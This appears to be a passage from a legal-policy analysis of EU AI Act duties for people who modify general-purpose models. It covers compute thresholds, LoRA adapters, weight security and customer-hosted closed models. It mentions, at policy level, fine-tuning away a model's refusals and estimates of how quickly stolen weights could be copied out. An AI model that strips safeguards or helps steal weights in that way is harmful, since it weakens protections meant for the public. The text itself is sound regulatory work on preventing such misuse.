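Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means they always agree. The result depends heavily on the questions, so the researchers prefer to compare broad capabilities.

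The European Commission (2025) says the research centre's studies informed the Guidelines, but it kept compute as the test for when a modifier becomes a provider. Measuring behaviour would not have fully solved the problem, because a model whose refusals someone has removed may score the same as before on every capability, even though it is much more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and leave measuring those tendencies to later work. Their capability measure also treats losses and gains alike, so a modifier who made a model forget dangerous biology could appear to have created a new model.

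Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the modification introduces or increases risks. This would cover the hate-speech model, and it fits the Commission's standard, which includes a significant change in systemic risk. It would be harder to apply than a compute threshold alone, since a small company would have to judge risks that large laboratories struggle to measure. It would also do little about anonymous users who upload models with the refusals removed, because they are unlikely to do the check or answer letters from the AI Office.

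Another approach would put more responsibility on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists possible duties to prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or to refuse access to people who have broken the rules before. These duties could work for fine-tuning on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can put such limits in the licence but cannot enforce them technically.

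Of these options, adding a risk check looks the most useful for companies that sell modified models under their own names, because the AI Office can find them and ask what they tested. This would not require a change in the law, since the Commission already calls the one-third threshold indicative and has said that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. The Commission would also need to revise the FAQ, which says that only large modifications count. Otherwise, a company that the AI Office treated as a provider because of a small modification would have good reason to object.

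## Which weights a modifier must protect

When a company modifies an open model heavily enough to become its provider, some of its new duties cover only its own changes. Under paragraph 68 of the Guidelines, it must document only the modification and the data used for it. The European Commission takes this limit from recital 109 of the Act. Paragraphs 70 and 71, on modified systemic-risk models, contain no such limit. The modifier of such a model must notify the Commission and comply with all of Article 55, including the security duty.

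The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties after a large modification as documenting the changes and the new training data. It does not mention Article 55 at that point, so a modifier who reads only this shorter guidance could miss that Article 55 may also apply. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, confirms that Article 55 applies if the original model has systemic risk, but does not discuss what the modifier has to secure.

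Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, but the Commission applies that limit only to Article 53, and the recital's only example is documentation. Similarly, the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, has a recital that limits the transparency commitments to the modification, but the safety and security chapter has no equivalent. A modifier could still argue that recital 109 limits the security duty too, because it refers to "the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models" in general.

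When the original model is open, this dispute hardly affects what must be kept secret, because on either reading the modifier must guard what it added and nobody needs to guard the public original. The dispute matters more when the original is closed.

No official appears to have explained publicly which weights a modifier must protect. The table separates what the texts establish from what one has to infer.

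| Case | What the texts establish | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model modified above the threshold, new weights private | Article 55 applies to the modifier | The modifier must guard the new weights but not the public original |
| Small add-on file for a public model | Fine-tuning is a kind of modification | If the security duty applies, the file needs the same protection as a full set of weights |
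| Modification below the threshold | The modifier normally has no provider duties | Nobody has to secure the modified weights under the rules for general-purpose models |
| Closed systemic-risk model on a customer's machines | The original provider's duty continues | The provider must protect the customer's copies through technology and contracts |

### Private models built on public ones

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test. A company takes an open model that scores 50, trains it enough to count as the provider of the new version, and sells access through an API without publishing the new weights. If the new version scores 58 and the best open model also beats it at every other dangerous task, the Code's exemption for weaker models applies, even though the company has greatly improved the original. If the new version scores 65, the exemption should not apply, because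 someone who stole the weights would get a better hacking tool than anyone can download.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes almost every weight in a model, so the modifier has to protect the whole modified file. It also has to protect any checkpoints that the exemption does not cover. It does not need to keep its copy of the original model secret.

Some of the modified copies may be on another company's servers. While training Composer 2, Cursor repeatedly sent new weights to Fireworks, which ran copies of the model. If Cursor is the provider of a systemic-risk model, its security duty should cover those copies. A signatory in the same position would have to list them in its register.

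A company may have these duties even if it never offers the model to anyone. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used a heavily modified model only to decide on loans could therefore count as its provider.

A modifier may also have to secure its version of a model before the original developer has to comply. Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 405B into line with the Act, because it released the model before August 2025. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes such an older model.

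Repeated small modifications make it harder to determine when the security duties start. Orrick notes that the Guidelines do not specify whether one company's successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep track of them. If they did add up, a company that used 3% of the original compute each month would pass the one-third threshold in the twelfth month, when it might already have a year's worth of unprotected checkpoints.

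Most companies whose modifications exceed the threshold should be able to afford the security. A modification large enough to make a company the provider of a model already above the systemic-risk threshold takes at least about one third of 10^25 FLOP. That much compute costs about $3.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, on the Commission's assumptions about the hardware. But a company with that budget could still struggle to withstand the attackers the Code defines, who can spend up to €1 million on one operation.

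### Small add-on files

Many developers fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. They train a small extra file, called an adapter, that works only together with the original. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the modified weights are

W′ = W + B × A

W is one of the model's large tables of numbers and stays fixed, while the developer trains two much smaller tables, B and A. In Llama 3.1 405B, W might have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 524,000 numbers, 0.2% as many as W. An adapter of this kind for all the model's main tables would take up about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for the model itself.

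The Code has no specific rule for adapters. Hacker and Holweg classify them as fine-tuning, which the Commission considers a way of modifying a model. An adapter's numbers are also parameters, so an unpublished adapter fits the Code's phrase "unreleased model parameters". Since anyone can download the original model, a thief who takes the adapter gets the complete modified model. The adapter should therefore be protected like a full set of weights, although no text expressly requires this.

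An outside modifier who trains an adapter will almost never exceed the one-third threshold. Each token still passes through the whole model, but the software calculates adjustments only for the adapter, so training takes about four operations per parameter for each token instead of six. To exceed one third of the original compute, the modifier would need more than half as many tokens as the original developer used. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is over 7.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone is likely to use on such a small file.

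Adapters matter more for original providers than for modifiers, because the one-third test does not apply to original providers. The Commission counts everything a provider later does to its own model as part of the same model. If a company publishes a systemic-risk model but withholds an adapter that makes the model better at finding security flaws, it should protect that adapter, however little compute was used to train it. The Code's exemption could still apply if the combined model is weaker than an open one. If the company also publishes the adapter, its duty to keep the adapter secret ends, because anyone can then assemble the complete model.

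Adapters are also harder to protect because they are quicker to copy. At 1 megabit per second, copying the adapter would take less than three hours, compared with about 75 days for the full model's 810 gigabytes. Limits on outgoing data therefore give the company much less time to notice a theft, so it has to rely more on restricting who can access the file.

### Modifications below the threshold

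A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its notes normally has no duty under Chapter V to secure the result. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that sells a product built on a modestly fine-tuned model remains only the provider of that product. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson justified this policy by saying that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes should not burden them with all the obligations.

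The same is normally true of someone who uses little compute to remove a model's refusals, although the threshold is only indicative. Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge report seeing institutions quickly and materially change open models' capabilities by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets. But until the Commission treats someone who makes such a small modification as a provider, most modifiers will reasonably rely on the compute threshold.

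The Act doesn't require anyone to secure a private copy of an open model whose refusals have been removed. This gap does little harm in most cases, because a thief can download the open model and remove the refusals cheaply. It matters more when a modifier has rare data. Suppose a security company has thousands of detailed records of real break-ins and uses them to make an open model much better at hacking. If the training takes little compute, the company can lawfully store the weights with no more protection than other law requires, even though the security duty would cover the same variant if the original provider had made it.

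Orrick suggests that responsibility for a model modified below the threshold implicitly stays with the original provider, except where the modifier sells it under its own name. This makes some sense for documentation, which the original provider can update if the modifier supplies the details. It makes much less sense for security, because the original provider of an open model usually doesn't know who has modified it and has no access to the modifier's servers. The Guidelines do not state that the original provider must secure such copies, and it would be unreasonable to infer that duty.

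Other laws may still apply to the modifier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points to the EU's data protection law, which covers personal data used in fine-tuning, and to the Cyber Resilience Act. A modifier may also have to pay for harm its model causes. The Guidelines do not cover liability, but Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the revised Product Liability Directive. They think the same test should decide who is a new provider and who is a new manufacturer. These laws give modifiers reasons to be careful, but none is designed to keep dangerous weights secret.

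### Closed weights on a customer's machines

Some customers, such as banks and defence companies, do not want to send their data to a model provider's servers. The provider may instead install a closed model on the customer's machines and let the customer fine-tune it there. This places the model on the market but doesn't make the weights publicly available for download. Commitment 6 therefore still applies if the provider has signed the Code, unless the model falls under the exemption for weaker models.

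The customer will usually stay below the one-third threshold and have no duty under Article 55. The provider's secret then depends on companies that the AI Office cannot hold to that duty. With 20 such customers, each with a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

if the leaks are independent. The percentages are invented, but Mistral has already lost a model's weights through a customer's employee.

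The provider can reduce this risk with confidential computing, which lets the customer's staff use and fine-tune the model without being able to read its weights. But the customer has physical access to the machines, the kind of access the TEE.fail attack exploited, so the provider also needs a good contract.

Orrick recommends contract terms that require customers to report modifications, allow audits, restrict what they may change and cover fines that their breaches cause. It proposes these terms for compliance in general, but the audits could also check how customers store the weights. A provider worried about theft should add a duty to report security breaches immediately. A signatory's five days for reporting a breach to the AI Office start only when it learns that its model was involved, so a customer who waits a month to tell it delays the report by a month. The contract should also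 require the customer to delete the weights when the contract ends.

These terms should also cover the customer's modified version, which contains almost everything of value in the original. If the customer trained an adapter, that version still includes the original weights unchanged. The Guidelines treat further training by an independent customer differently from the provider's own work, so a provider could claim that it isn't responsible for protecting the customer's version. That would defeat the purpose of Commitment 6, since a leak of that version would release most of what the provider is trying to keep secret.

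If the customer exceeds the threshold, the provider must secure its original model and the customer must secure the new version. The wording of the customer's duty suggests that it covers the whole new version. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the duty as requiring protection for the model, with no exception for the parts that someone else trained. The customer might still rely on recital 109 to argue that it has to protect only its changes.

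Control may matter more than compute in such cases. According to the CADE Project, the AI Office wrote in an FAQ that obligations may change with how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. A customer that runs the model on its own machines has a lot of that control. The CADE Project does not report how the Office would apply this to security.

### What the original provider still owes

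The original provider of a systemic-risk model has to consider ordinary modifications when it assesses the model's risks. The Guidelines do not state this directly, but paragraph 65 implies it by treating only the effects of very large modifications as unforeseeable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* casts doubt on whether original developers can predict every modification, so the duty should cover only likely kinds, such as removing refusals or training the model on biology.

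Modifiers may know too little about the original model to assess their own version. Under the Code, signatories must give companies that build the model into their products the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days of a request. A modifier who only publishes new weights, without building a product, can't rely on that rule. In the Code's recital on cooperation, signatories recognise the importance of working with modifiers on systemic risk, possibly through agreements to share information, but the recital doesn't commit them to it.

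Signatories must also make it easy for modifiers to report serious incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities. Orrick notes that the Act does not require modifiers to send information to the original provider. A licence could require it, although Orrick warns that extra terms could make an open model lose its exemption from the documentation duties. Systemic-risk models never qualify for that exemption, so their providers can require incident reports in the licence without losing anything under the Act, though careless or malicious users will probably ignore the requirement.

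When someone reports harm, the original provider and the modifier need to find out whose work caused it. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original model and giving it the same inputs as the modified one. If only the modified version produces the harmful answer, the modification is the likely cause. This comparison is easier with an open model, because anyone can run the original. Hacker and Holweg also recommend that the original provider test the model in general use and the modifier test it in the setting where people will use it.

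The Code does not restore the duty to keep weights secret once they are published, however dangerous someone's modification proves to be. Recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives some support for a wider duty because it mentions "circumvention of safety measures" alongside leaks and theft. Removing a downloaded model's refusals is arguably such a circumvention, but the provider cannot prevent it on other people's machines.

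The original provider must protect new weights that it produces after publication. If the provider hires another company to improve its open model, the Commission counts the result as part of the provider's own model. It is less clear whether the same applies when the provider acquires a version that an independent modifier has already trained, because the Guidelines mention only development by the provider or on its behalf. The provider should still protect that version once it starts using or developing it.

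A modification can also force a signatory to reopen its risk assessment. If researchers show that a cheap fine-tune makes a published model much better at hacking, the signatory may have to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6. If it also decides not to publish the next version's weights, it has to keep protecting them.
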